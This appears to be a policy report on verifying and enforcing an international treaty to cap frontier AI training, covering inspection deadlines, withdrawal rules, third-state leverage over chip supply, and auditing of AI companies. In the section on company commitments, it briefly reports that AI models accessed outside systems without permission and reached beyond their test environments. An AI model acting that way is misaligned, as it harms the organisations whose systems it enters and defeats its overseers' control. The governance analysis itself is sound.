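The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. By month 31.8, only 4.2 months of the planned 36-month pause remain, which is less time than a cheat would need. The game therefore no longer applies, so this endpoint doesn't mean that cooperation has collapsed.

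In this example, each month the leader takes to respond after a finding shortens cooperation by about four months. Cooperation lasts until month 14.8 if the response takes one month, but only until month 10.9 if it takes two.

Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The model assumes that findings are always true and public, and its monitoring cost does not count any secrets that inspectors might expose. The leader's own window stays at 12 months. The model also treats reaching the frozen frontier as decisive, even though the leader in Gan's simulation restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage first. Different assumptions change the dates a lot. If the countries start level and a 12-month advance is decisive, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, but it never starts if a six-month advance is enough.

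Deterrence is also weak at these levels of monitoring. At the start of the pause, the leader would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret advance in time, which is just enough to make cheating unattractive on average. A government that wanted a 90 per cent chance would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

In a variant where racing is much riskier, the leader would at first rather lose its position than restart the race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can hold only from then until month 10.4.

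The model has no third parties, so nobody judges the evidence, and the only punishment for cheating is that the other country starts racing again. Suppose guarantors could take a further 1.0 from a follower caught in time. The same calculation then requires a window of only about 4.4 months, which the follower's path reaches around month 30.6. If the guarantors imposed this penalty half the time, cooperation would last until just after month 25. The penalty of 1.0 is arbitrary, but it shows that a guarantee could prolong a pause without extra monitoring.

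### A time budget for A and B

A and B's treaty caps training instead of pausing it, but the same logic applies. This example assumes B starts a forbidden run on its 30,000 missing chips just after the inspectorate's monthly check. Below, the deadlines for B's reply and for entry come from MIRI's draft, and the 12-hour limit for blocking an inspection comes from the chemical weapons rule. The other figures are guesses.

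| Step | Days allowed | Day on which it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectorate compares deliveries with B's declaration | 30 | 30 |
| B explains the gap | 5 | 35 |
| Members have 12 hours to block an inspection, and B has 24 hours to open the site | 2, rounded up | 37 |
| Inspectors examine the site and re-run samples | 10 | 47 |
| The council rules | 7 | 54 |
| A and the guarantors put their response into effect | 14 | 68 |

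The response arrives 28 days before the run would finish. MIRI's draft requires states to update their chip registers every 90 days. If the inspectorate compared the figures at that interval, the response would come on day 128, a month too late. Under the draft, new chips would also be tracked from the factory, so verification would not depend on the registers alone.

The timetable works only against hidden stocks of up to about 42,000 chips. A secret site with 100,000 would finish the run in 29 days, before the first check. The timetable will also go out of date. If B's hidden capacity doubled, the run would take 48 days, and the inspectorate would have to make weekly comparisons to shorten the timetable to 45 days.

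Almost half of the 68 days pass before anyone notices the gap, so faster reporting would save more time than rushing the council. A refusal of entry should go straight to a ruling, which would save the ten days of examination. Stopping deliveries on day 68 would punish B but would not interrupt a run on chips it already has. While the council considers the evidence, it could order B to switch off the suspect site and treat a refusal as a breach.

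### What MIRI's draft treaty would allow

MIRI has published two versions of its proposed treaty, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations to prevent the creation of superintelligence. The versions differ on who decides whether a party has cheated. In the annotated draft, a 15-member council decides on challenge inspections by simple majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on this council but no veto.

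In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) instead propose a council that would approve inspections by consensus and initially include only the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself. They expect both countries to insist on this much control. To partly compensate for the veto, they would give both countries everything the treaty's technical body learns. Each country would also do its own verification.

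The deadlines are the same in both versions. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. It must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision. Meanwhile, other parties may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The accused and the accuser must both approve the inspectors, so B could stall by rejecting them, although agreeing on lists of inspectors in advance would limit this.

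The drafters also let a technical official act before governments vote. The director-general could lower the training limit immediately in an emergency, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A and B could use the same arrangement for a temporary shutdown order.

If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. But a party with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project can take what the draft calls Protective Actions without waiting for that finding. MIRI describes these as escalating from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. They can include military strikes, and other parties promise not to retaliate.

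MIRI's version resembles the Cyprus guarantee of 1960, which let each guarantor decide for itself when to act, but it has better limits. The acting state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not occupy territory permanently. The council reviews the action afterwards, but in the two-member council the attacking state could block a finding against itself. Combining this right to attack with the inspection veto is worse, because if B blocks an inspection, A has no agreed way to enter the site but can still claim a treaty right to bomb it.

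Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty permits, so open rules deter cheating and restrain misuse better than silence. They hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling. States are more likely to wait under the majority rule, which is likely to produce a ruling.

### Four months' notice or twelve

A party can also escape a limit by leaving the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed the exit rules of major arms control and environmental treaties. None of the treaties set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most let a single state leave, often by citing "extraordinary events" that endanger its supreme interests. Notice periods range from three months in New START to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation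 Treaty, but the treaty's Article X requires three.

He proposes an AI agreement that lasts five years while a new organisation works out when states could safely relax the limits. A party could leave earlier with four months' notice. His main worry is that a country outside the agreement will buy enough chips to match the leaders. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could withdraw in time to stay ahead. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

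MIRI's draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time the state must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and it can still face Protective Actions after it leaves. These terms are meant to prevent a member from using the agreement to build up its strength and then leaving. But they also make withdrawal so burdensome that a government might refuse to join, or might cheat instead of giving notice.

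In the running example, B could obey the cap until its last day as a member and then reach 10²⁶ operations in about eight days on its 370,000 declared chips. The notice period is therefore nearly all the warning A would get. Four months' notice would cover the one or two months that Gan's leader might need to restart its own research, but it may be too short for an embargo to have much effect, because B would keep its existing chips.

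A twelve-month notice period would give the guarantors more time, but it could keep a state bound while its rival cheats. By month 18.9 of Gan's pause, the leader would have less than seven months to respond, so it could not wait a year to be free of its obligations. A and B should therefore be able to withdraw with a year's notice if they change their minds, and the victim of a serious breach should be able to suspend the limits as soon as the council confirms the breach. The general law of treaties already allows suspension after a material breach, but writing it into the agreement would prevent an argument about procedure while the run continued.

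The treaty should also cover a party that gives notice of withdrawal and then changes its mind. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. When it withdrew again in January 2003, it claimed that only that one day of notice remained. Many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal. A and B's treaty should require a state that cancels its notice to serve the full notice period again if it later decides to leave.

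## What could third states guarantee in an AI agreement?

If A and B are the United States and China, the five guarantors in their treaty can't enforce a ruling militarily. They can more credibly promise to stop supplying something the violator needs, provided they can bear the loss. Some could also hold things in trust, such as a building, a key or a reserve.

| Instrument | States with the means | Trigger |
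|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips, memory or chipmaking machines | The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | A ruling that a party has broken the cap |
| Hosting data centres under agreed conditions | States with spare power and capital, such as the United Arab Emirates | Forbidden work at the site, or a ruling against its owner |
| Holding one of several keys needed to run chips | Any states that both powers accept | No certificate of compliance when a licence comes up for renewal |
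| Assuring access to AI's benefits | A host state and the countries that fund a reserve | A complying state loses its supply for political reasons |
| Joint economic penalties | Large markets, such as the EU, Japan, Britain and India | A ruling that a party has broken the cap |

### Withholding chips and the machines that make them

The Netherlands has the simplest form of leverage because the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Taiwan fabricates 92 per cent of leading-edge logic chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints. Koopmanschap and Barten add that Taiwan's TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging used in AI chips, with no alternative at a comparable scale.

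Unlike a monopolist, South Korea can't cut off the supply of high-bandwidth memory without partners, because two of the three makers are Korean but the third, Micron, is American. A Korean embargo on China would need American help, and one on the United States would not affect Micron's output.

An embargo also leaves the violator with the chips it already has, so it punishes the violator by making it fall behind over several years. Suppose B owns 400,000 chips and 10 per cent of them fail each year. After two years without deliveries, B would still have 324,000, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about nine days. If A began with the same number and doubled it every year, A would have 1.6 million by then, about five times as many as B.

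Withholding chipmaking machines would also cost the guarantor money. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year. The article is about the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress that would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, Washington would apply its own controls to their equipment. The Dutch trade minister told parliament in November that his country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). If Washington can decide when the Netherlands withholds machines, Beijing has little reason to regard the Dutch as an independent guarantor.

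The threat of a cutoff works even less well against the United States. Taiwan depends on American arms and support, so it could hardly promise to cut off American companies. China, which claims Taiwan as part of its territory, would also be unlikely to accept it as a guarantor state.

Restricting sales may also weaken a supplier's leverage. ASML's finance chief argues that limits on sales push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and unlimited sales of machines would also make China less dependent on later deliveries of chips. To address this, the draft by Scher and colleagues presumes approval for sales of chips to parties but not for sales of chipmaking equipment, because a party could use the equipment to build up its own production and then withdraw.

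Smugglers can undo part of an embargo. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that they shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers, while one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Smuggling on that scale would not let B keep up with A, but it could supply a small secret site.

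### A host's power switch and a shared key

A state that hosts a data centre controls the land and the electricity supply, so it could agree to provide power only while the inspectorate certifies that the work inside complies with the agreement. The United Arab Emirates is an obvious candidate, as the first foreign partner in the American data-centre programme Stargate. But Chatham House, a British think tank, says the country gave up its hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI. It would therefore lose a great deal by switching off an American site.

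The penalty is also limited to the chips abroad. If A keeps a fifth of its chips in host states, it can still use the other four-fifths after every host cuts the power. Hosting may benefit the host more than it strengthens the treaty. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that middle powers (states with large economies or important industries, but far weaker than the United States or China) build secure data centres for AI companies in return for guaranteed access to the best models.

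If chips carried flexHEG devices and needed a regular licence to keep running, outsiders who held the keys could disable chips inside a country by refusing to renew the licence. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of their work on these devices, suggest letting each bloc of states disable much of the others' compute this way. They don't expect anybody to use this veto often. It is meant to give states that are behind some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share technology.

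In A and B's treaty, the five guarantors could hold the keys to both powers' chips and sign a new licence every three months. The treaty would have to set the number of signatures each licence needs. Suppose the guarantors decide independently, and each refuses to sign with probability 0.7 after a breach. In a quarter without a breach, each refuses with probability 0.05, because of error or outside pressure.

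| Signatures needed | Chance that the licence lapses after a real breach | Chance of a wrongful lapse within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 99.8% | 64% |
| 4 of 5 | 97% | 9% |
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 0.5% |
| 2 of 5 | 53% | 0.01% |

Requiring three signatures out of five looks like a sensible compromise. If A and B each chose two guarantors and agreed on the fifth, the two chosen by either power would need the fifth state's cooperation to stop the other power's chips or to keep their own side's running. All the pressure would then fall on that state, so the figures in the table are probably too optimistic.

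One advantage of keys over any embargo is that a licence expires if the guarantors can't agree to renew it. Under an embargo, trade continues until they agree to stop it, which protects the violator while each guarantor waits for another to act.

The obvious way to get around a key is to use chips that don't need one. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state that can make its own chips could gradually leave such an arrangement by producing them without the device, though other states would have time to react.

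Forethought goes further and suggests that allies of the United States might demand "kill switches" on American data centres, so that they could destroy the sites if Washington cut off their access to AI. It sees this as an option for much later, once governments take the stakes more seriously. Withdrawing a licence is a more believable threat, since the guarantors can restore it the next day if they have made a mistake.

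### Assured supply, and the fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Third states can also guarantee that a country which accepts limits won't lose the benefits of the technology. Such guarantees already exist for nuclear power. A country that buys reactor fuel from abroad may fear being cut off for political reasons and build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for weapons. An assured fuel supply removes one reason to build the plant.

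The IAEA has owned a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019. It stores the uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, which received 32 cylinders in October 2019 and 28 in December. The agency says the stock could power a large city for three years.

A state can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it can't get fuel on the market or through any other arrangement. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, and the IAEA's board must not be considering any safeguards problem in that state. According to AsiaNews (2015), the buyer may not enrich, process or re-export the fuel without the agency's consent.

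Kazakhstan is responsible for safety and security at the plant, but the IAEA owns and controls the uranium, so Kazakhstan has no say over who may buy it. The buyer also doesn't have to trust a promise of future deliveries, because the fuel already exists. By contrast, most of the treaty guarantees since 1839 depended on what a government would decide to do in a crisis.

The bank still depends on neighbouring states. When the IAEA's board approved the agreement with Kazakhstan, it also approved a transit agreement with Russia, which has a large nuclear fuel industry. If Russia were the supplier that cut a customer off, a promise to send replacement fuel across Russian territory would be a poor guarantee. The reserve is also small, and three large cities that lost their supply at the same time would use it up in a year.

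The plant's managers, quoted in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, say that no state has ever requested fuel from the bank. That may mean the market works well, or that the conditions are too strict for the bank to be useful. The bank can still be worth having as insurance even if no state draws on it, but without a request, we don't know whether the IAEA would deliver fuel over a great power's objections.

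An AI version could be a data centre that the inspectorate owns on a guarantor's soil. Ten thousand chips at $20,000 each would cost $200 million, excluding the building and electricity. Chips go out of date much faster than stored uranium, and replacing them every four years would cost an average of $50 million a year. Delivery would be simpler than for uranium because users could connect remotely, and the inspectorate could check that nobody was training a forbidden model.

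The reserve would also need models to run. Storage is easy, because the weights of the top openly available models total only about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026). For closed models, companies in A and B would have to deposit copies, update them and trust the host to prevent theft. If they stopped updating the copies, the reserve would lose much of its value within a year or two.

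The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes a similar incentive for states that join its treaty: access to members' supervised computing for socially useful work, with technical help for poorer countries. Under MIRI's plan, the members with the computers would provide this access and could withdraw it, whereas a fuel-bank model would let a complying state draw on the reserve without asking the country that had cut it off. Iran had no such fallback when the United States withdrew sanctions relief. But a reserve of 10,000 chips would mean little to A or B, so it would help keep smaller states in the agreement but do little to restrain the two powers.

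### Economic penalties and the middle-power coalition

Large economies could jointly promise to stop buying from a violator. The MIRI team suggests import bans on AI services from countries outside its proposed treaty, which would deprive AI companies of foreign customers. The Iran deal is a discouraging precedent, since European governments could not persuade their own companies to ignore American sanctions. Dependence on AI could make a ban even harder. As Forethought notes, the more middle powers use frontier AI, the more the companies would lose by cutting them off. The middle powers would also lose more from an import ban.

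*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that, without a treaty, middle powers have little chance of winning a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and can't stop the race alone. Many would side with Washington or Beijing, a choice the paper calls a "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron develops superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a major war. Even then, the middle power has no recourse if the patron stops respecting its sovereignty.

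The same researchers have since proposed that middle powers form a coalition to prevent superintelligence, without waiting for either superpower's consent. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed a stated red line, every member would impose the matching penalty at the same time. Penalties would start with tighter export controls and rise through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence and use force before being attacked.

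The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The researchers hope that as the coalition grew, one superpower would eventually be tempted to join, because membership would let that superpower seriously damage its rival.

The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea together have more than a quarter of world output but less than a tenth of the population, so they would need India or several other populous countries to meet the population threshold. A coalition could meet both thresholds without Taiwan or South Korea, but it would then have much less to withhold. A third threshold, for the share of chip production that members control, would measure the coalition's leverage better.

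One critic objected that Washington has many ways to pressure middle powers and could use them on one member at a time, making early defection attractive. China has its own ways to pressure them. The proposal's drafters conceded that their first version didn't deal with this. They suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave, but thought the coalition would hold only if governments were deeply convinced of the danger. They argued that a country is hard to bribe if its leaders believe that even the best outcome of the race is domination by a superpower.

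Penalties for leaving might have to be large to keep a threatened member in the coalition. Suppose membership is worth 5 to each of ten states, and a superpower threatens one of them with a loss of 8 unless it quits. Staying is now worth −3 to that state, so the penalty for leaving must exceed 3 to keep it in. If the threat rises to 12, the penalty must exceed 7, which may deter cautious governments from joining. Compensating the threatened state would be cheaper, because the other nine could cover a loss of 8 by paying less than 0.9 each. Compensation would fail if the superpower threatened all ten at once, though the superpower would also lose more by doing so.

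The Dutch are already looking for help of this kind against the MATCH Act. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the trade minister is working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill and may consider countermeasures. But the minister thinks an American limit on sales to one superpower goes "far, far too far", and the coalition would ask him to restrict sales to both.

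The critic also doubted that economic pressure would work if American or Chinese leaders expected superintelligence within two to five years, since they might accept enormous losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The drafters largely agreed, so they included the right of self-defence. But a legal right to start a war is of little use to a coalition that can't win one against a superpower. The few candidate members with nuclear weapons could threaten a superpower, but carrying out the threat would be suicidal.

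### What the leading powers could promise in return

Weaker states have less reason to make threats if the state leading in AI can reassure them. Aarne and Petrie describe two promises that leading states might make. A balance of power guarantee would prevent any one state from getting too far ahead in AI. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader pull ahead but commit it not to use AI to threaten other countries' security, particularly by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

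States could guarantee a balance of power in several ways. They could cap the compute used in training, as A and B do, although better algorithms would still let one side advance. A cap on all the compute in each country's data centres would need only good tracking of the chip supply. Leading states could also share access to their best models, accept a mutual veto such as the licence keys, or move all frontier development into one international project. Every version requires the leading state to give up much of its advantage.

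A sovereignty guarantee requires less, so leaders would prefer it, but outsiders would find it much harder to check. States can restrict a known threat to deterrence, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which Washington left 30 years later, but they can't easily list weapons that nobody has invented. Aarne and Petrie think that verifying such a promise in the long term would mean monitoring a country's entire research system.

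*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable. It identifies a power shift problem, in which a penalty that seems large today may look trivial once AI has made the leader far stronger. For example, a penalty of 30 deters the leader from breaking the promise when it would gain 10 by doing so, but not if the gain later grows to 100. The paper also describes a type shift problem, in which the leader's intentions change with its government or with the temptation of overwhelming power.

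They propose combining public commitments with what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that make it difficult or impossible for the leader to crush its rivals later. They think full reassurance is very hard if everyone is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. But rivals are uncertain about that, and some may expect to catch up, so partial and temporary reassurance could be enough to prevent a war.

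A sovereignty guarantee is a negative assurance, a promise not to violate another state's sovereignty, like those Russia gave Ukraine in the Budapest Memorandum and later broke. Third states could make such a guarantee more reliable by keeping control of something the leading AI state needs. Aarne and Petrie raise the possibility of deliberately spreading out the chip supply chain so that no single bloc can produce chips alone. Lagging states would have to insist on this early, because they may have little left to bargain with by the time new weapons appear.

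### How long the leverage may last

China is the clearest case, because its companies are trying to replace ASML's machines. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use. It suggests starting estimates of the mid-2030s for immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type that can still make fairly advanced chips, and the late 2030s for EUV machines. An obvious weakness of this method is that it relies on one company, which had nobody to copy.

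An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. The EUV forecasts disagree less than they seem to, because pre-commercial tools can be many years from commercial production. ASML had EUV machines at that stage in 2006 and took another 13 years to reach commercial production.

Recent news is consistent with a slow transition. China makes about five lithography machines a year and ASML makes 130, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. A Chinese EUV prototype has yet to produce any chips. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that one company's light source is three to five years from mass production, and a light source is only part of a machine. But the leverage is already incomplete, because China imported about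 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024 and can make chips with them now.

Better algorithms could erode the leverage sooner than Chinese lithography does. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years. A thousand H100s could do that in 12 days, and an embargo could not easily keep a thousand chips from anyone. Barnett therefore thinks governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

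The guarantors would have the most influence in a treaty's first years, while both powers still need large deliveries of new chips. During that time, they could limit sales to chips that require a shared licence. Each delivery would then increase the number of chips under the shared licence, while the older chips gradually wore out.

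## What role should companies, scientists and civil society have?

Companies own the chips and machines that give guarantor states their leverage, and most of the records that inspectors would want. Scientists can interpret those records, employees may know what is missing from them, and campaigners can keep a limit on AI from dropping off the political agenda after a change of government. These groups can take part in four ways, which give them very different amounts of power. Colombia's 2016 peace accord between the government and the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla army, involved all four kinds of participation.

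| Kind of participation | What the participant can do | Example from Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | Offer views that negotiators may ignore | Sixty victims of the war addressed the negotiators in Havana |
| Supplying evidence | Report facts for someone else to assess | Former fighters tell monitors about threats and attacks |
| Carrying out checks | Assess whether the parties comply | A university institute tracks the promises in the accord |
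| Voting | Help make the decision | Citizens voted on the accord in a referendum |

In the October 2016 referendum, voters rejected the accord by 50.2 to 49.8 per cent, after four years of talks that included public forums as well as the victims' hearings. The negotiators revised the text, and Congress approved it the next month. Consultation had evidently not won over the accord's opponents, who got changes only by winning the vote.

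### Guarantors, companions and monitors in Colombia

Norway and Cuba were called guarantors in the talks, but neither promised to act against a side that broke its commitments. In practice they were mediators and witnesses. Cuba hosted most of the negotiations, and diplomats from both countries sat in on them and helped when the two sides got stuck. Venezuela and Chile had a lighter role as "accompanying" states. Each mainly reassured the side that trusted it more.

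Even this modest kind of guarantee can get the guarantor into trouble. Cuba and Norway were also guarantors of Colombia's talks with another guerrilla group, the ELN, and had signed a protocol for its negotiators' safe return if the talks failed. After the ELN bombed a police academy in Bogotá in 2019, a new Colombian government demanded that Cuba hand over the negotiators. Cuba refused, citing the protocol. In 2021 the United States gave that refusal as one reason for putting Cuba back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism. A state that guarantees an AI agreement should expect similar pressure from a party that later changes its mind.

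The UN does much of the checking. Its first mission monitored the ceasefire jointly with the government and the FARC, and collected almost 9,000 weapons. The current Verification Mission reports to the Security Council every 90 days. According to the United Nations (2026), it monitors the reintegration of former fighters, security guarantees and rural reform. The Council added the accord's chapter on Indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities to the mandate in 2023, but removed it in 2025.

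The accord also gives a monitoring role to the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame in the United States. The Kroc Institute (2026) has tracked 578 commitments since 2016. By the end of November 2023, it rated 32 per cent complete and 19 per cent well advanced, while the rest had made minimal progress or had not started. Progress was worse on the ethnic chapter, which the United States had promised to "accompany". Only 13 per cent of that chapter's commitments were complete by the institute's measure, according to FPIF, an American foreign policy publication.

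Having two monitors is useful here because the institute can keep reporting on a subject after the Security Council tells the UN mission to stop. They also measure different things, since the institute's headline figure counts setting up a committee and redistributing land as one commitment each, while the UN can measure the area of land involved. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (2026) puts the area with newly formalised titles at 3.9 million hectares by March 2026, or 56 per cent of the goal. At the average pace so far, the rest would take about seven more years.

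Neither monitor can make the government keep its promises. The UN has verified the killings of hundreds of former fighters, who had given up their weapons partly in return for protection. The monitoring was good, but nobody had promised to penalise the government if it failed to protect them.

### Does including civil society make peace last?

Nilsson (2012), in *Anchoring the Peace*, ran the first statistical test of whether peace agreements last longer when they include civil society groups such as churches, women's organisations and human rights groups. She studied 83 agreements signed between 1989 and 2004 and found that including civil society was associated with a 64 per cent lower risk that peace would fail. If an agreement otherwise had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, a reduction of that size would lower the risk to 3.6 per cent and raise the agreement's chance of lasting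 five years from 59 to 83 per cent.

The effect remained after Nilsson accounted for a country's level of development and the length and intensity of the war. But this finding has the same selection problem as research on guarantees, because leaders who mean to keep an agreement have less to fear from independent witnesses and may be more willing to include them.

Nilsson attributes the effect to legitimacy, because people are more likely to accept a settlement if groups they trust had a part in it. She found a particularly strong effect in countries that were not democracies. This fits her explanation, since their governments could not get the same legitimacy from elections. But autocrats who let human rights groups into a peace accord are unusual, so this result doesn't rule out selection either.

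The finding only partly applies to AI. A civil war settlement depends on villagers living beside former fighters, while a cap on training depends mainly on a few companies and governments complying. Public support would matter more when legislatures ratify the treaty and when a new government considers leaving it.

### Employers and workers with a vote

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, gives employers and workers a vote rather than only consulting them. Each member state sends four delegates to its annual conference, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers, and each delegate votes separately. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast, but it binds a state only if its government ratifies it.

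If everyone votes, employers hold a quarter of the votes and can't block a convention alone, but they can if one government delegate in six joins them. Governments hold only half the votes, so they can't pass a convention without some support from employers or workers.

Delegates can also file complaints, so no government has to accuse another, which governments are reluctant to do. In 1996, 25 workers' delegates filed a complaint against Myanmar over forced labour. An ILO commission confirmed widespread abuse two years later. In 2000 the conference asked members to review their dealings with Myanmar, the first time it had used its strongest enforcement power. Four years would be far too slow for responding to a secret training run.

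The drawback of this arrangement became clear in 2012, when employers disputed whether an ILO convention protected the right to strike and would not agree on which countries' violations to discuss. The conference committee responsible examined no individual cases that year.

An AI council with seats for developers would lack the balance of the ILO, where employers and trade unions have the same number of votes and usually want different things. AI developers have no equally organised opponent. Their employees often share the company's interests, especially employees who own shares, and campaign groups disagree widely about what an AI treaty should do.

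### Chemical companies and the inspection rules

Chemical manufacturers helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention but had no vote on the treaty. Their representatives met government negotiators at a conference in Canberra in 1989, and companies opened working plants for trial inspections. They wanted to protect trade secrets, and the final rules included detailed confidentiality duties, exempted plants below certain production thresholds from routine inspection, and allowed "managed access", which lets a site cover equipment or papers unrelated to the convention. Inspectors could then work in ordinary factories without presuming that the owners were violating the convention.

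Industry also helped get the convention ratified. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with states that have not joined it, and the American manufacturers' association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. The association lobbied for ratification, and the Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

Drug companies took the opposite side a few years later, when governments were negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The American industry opposed routine visits to its plants because it feared exposing commercial secrets. The US government rejected the draft in 2001, partly because of this opposition and partly for reasons of its own. Unlike the chemical companies, the drug companies had no market to lose if the negotiations failed. A and B's treaty would win more support from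 AI developers if it made membership the easiest way to buy advanced chips.

### What AI companies have agreed to so far

Outsiders can count chips, but developers know what the chips computed, how their models performed in tests and what went wrong. Several recent incidents became public because companies disclosed them. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments.

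The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino describes, followed on 29 September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, accepted four layers of control but no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they agreed the dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

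| Layer | What the companies agreed to do, and when |
|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work | Form it by 31 December |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December, with no date for finishing an audit |
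| An independent committee of the board | Aim to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January |

The auditors may start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Each company also hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the new deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. In October the task force had told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but a company could not easily estimate the penalty from that warning.

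The accord is still a useful start. It should give auditors practice inside the largest American developers, and it separates the people who run the controls from those who check them. But it covers safety controls rather than the size of training runs, and no Chinese company signed it, so B could not use it to check whether A was keeping to a cap.

The Dumfries House Principles commit developers to less. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions on international affairs, published the ten principles on 4 December after King Charles III met AI leaders in Scotland. They include calls for AI to be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" and for humans to stay accountable where the stakes are highest. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" and describes people from Google DeepMind,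 Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as participants who helped develop the text. LaCasse calls the companies signatories, which suggests a firmer commitment than the foundation's account does.

An inspector could not find a company in breach of most of these statements, though the guidance beneath them is a little more specific. One passage would let people appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about matters such as health or justice, and an outsider could check whether a company's product allowed that. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) notes that there is no body checking compliance, but predicts that campaigners and journalists will quote the principles back at companies that ignore them.

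### Who picks and pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to overlook problems. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less.

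Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show which one mattered most. AI auditing also depends much more on judgement than measuring smoke does. Still, the changes would be easy to copy. A and B's inspectorate could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them to developers, pay them from a fee on each declared data centre, and repeat a sample of their work.

Independent auditors can do little without access. To check the cap, an auditor would need the training logs, the chip records and permission to question engineers without a manager present. Developers will resist giving that access to a firm that also works for their competitors, so the treaty should bar auditors from working for those competitors for a few years.

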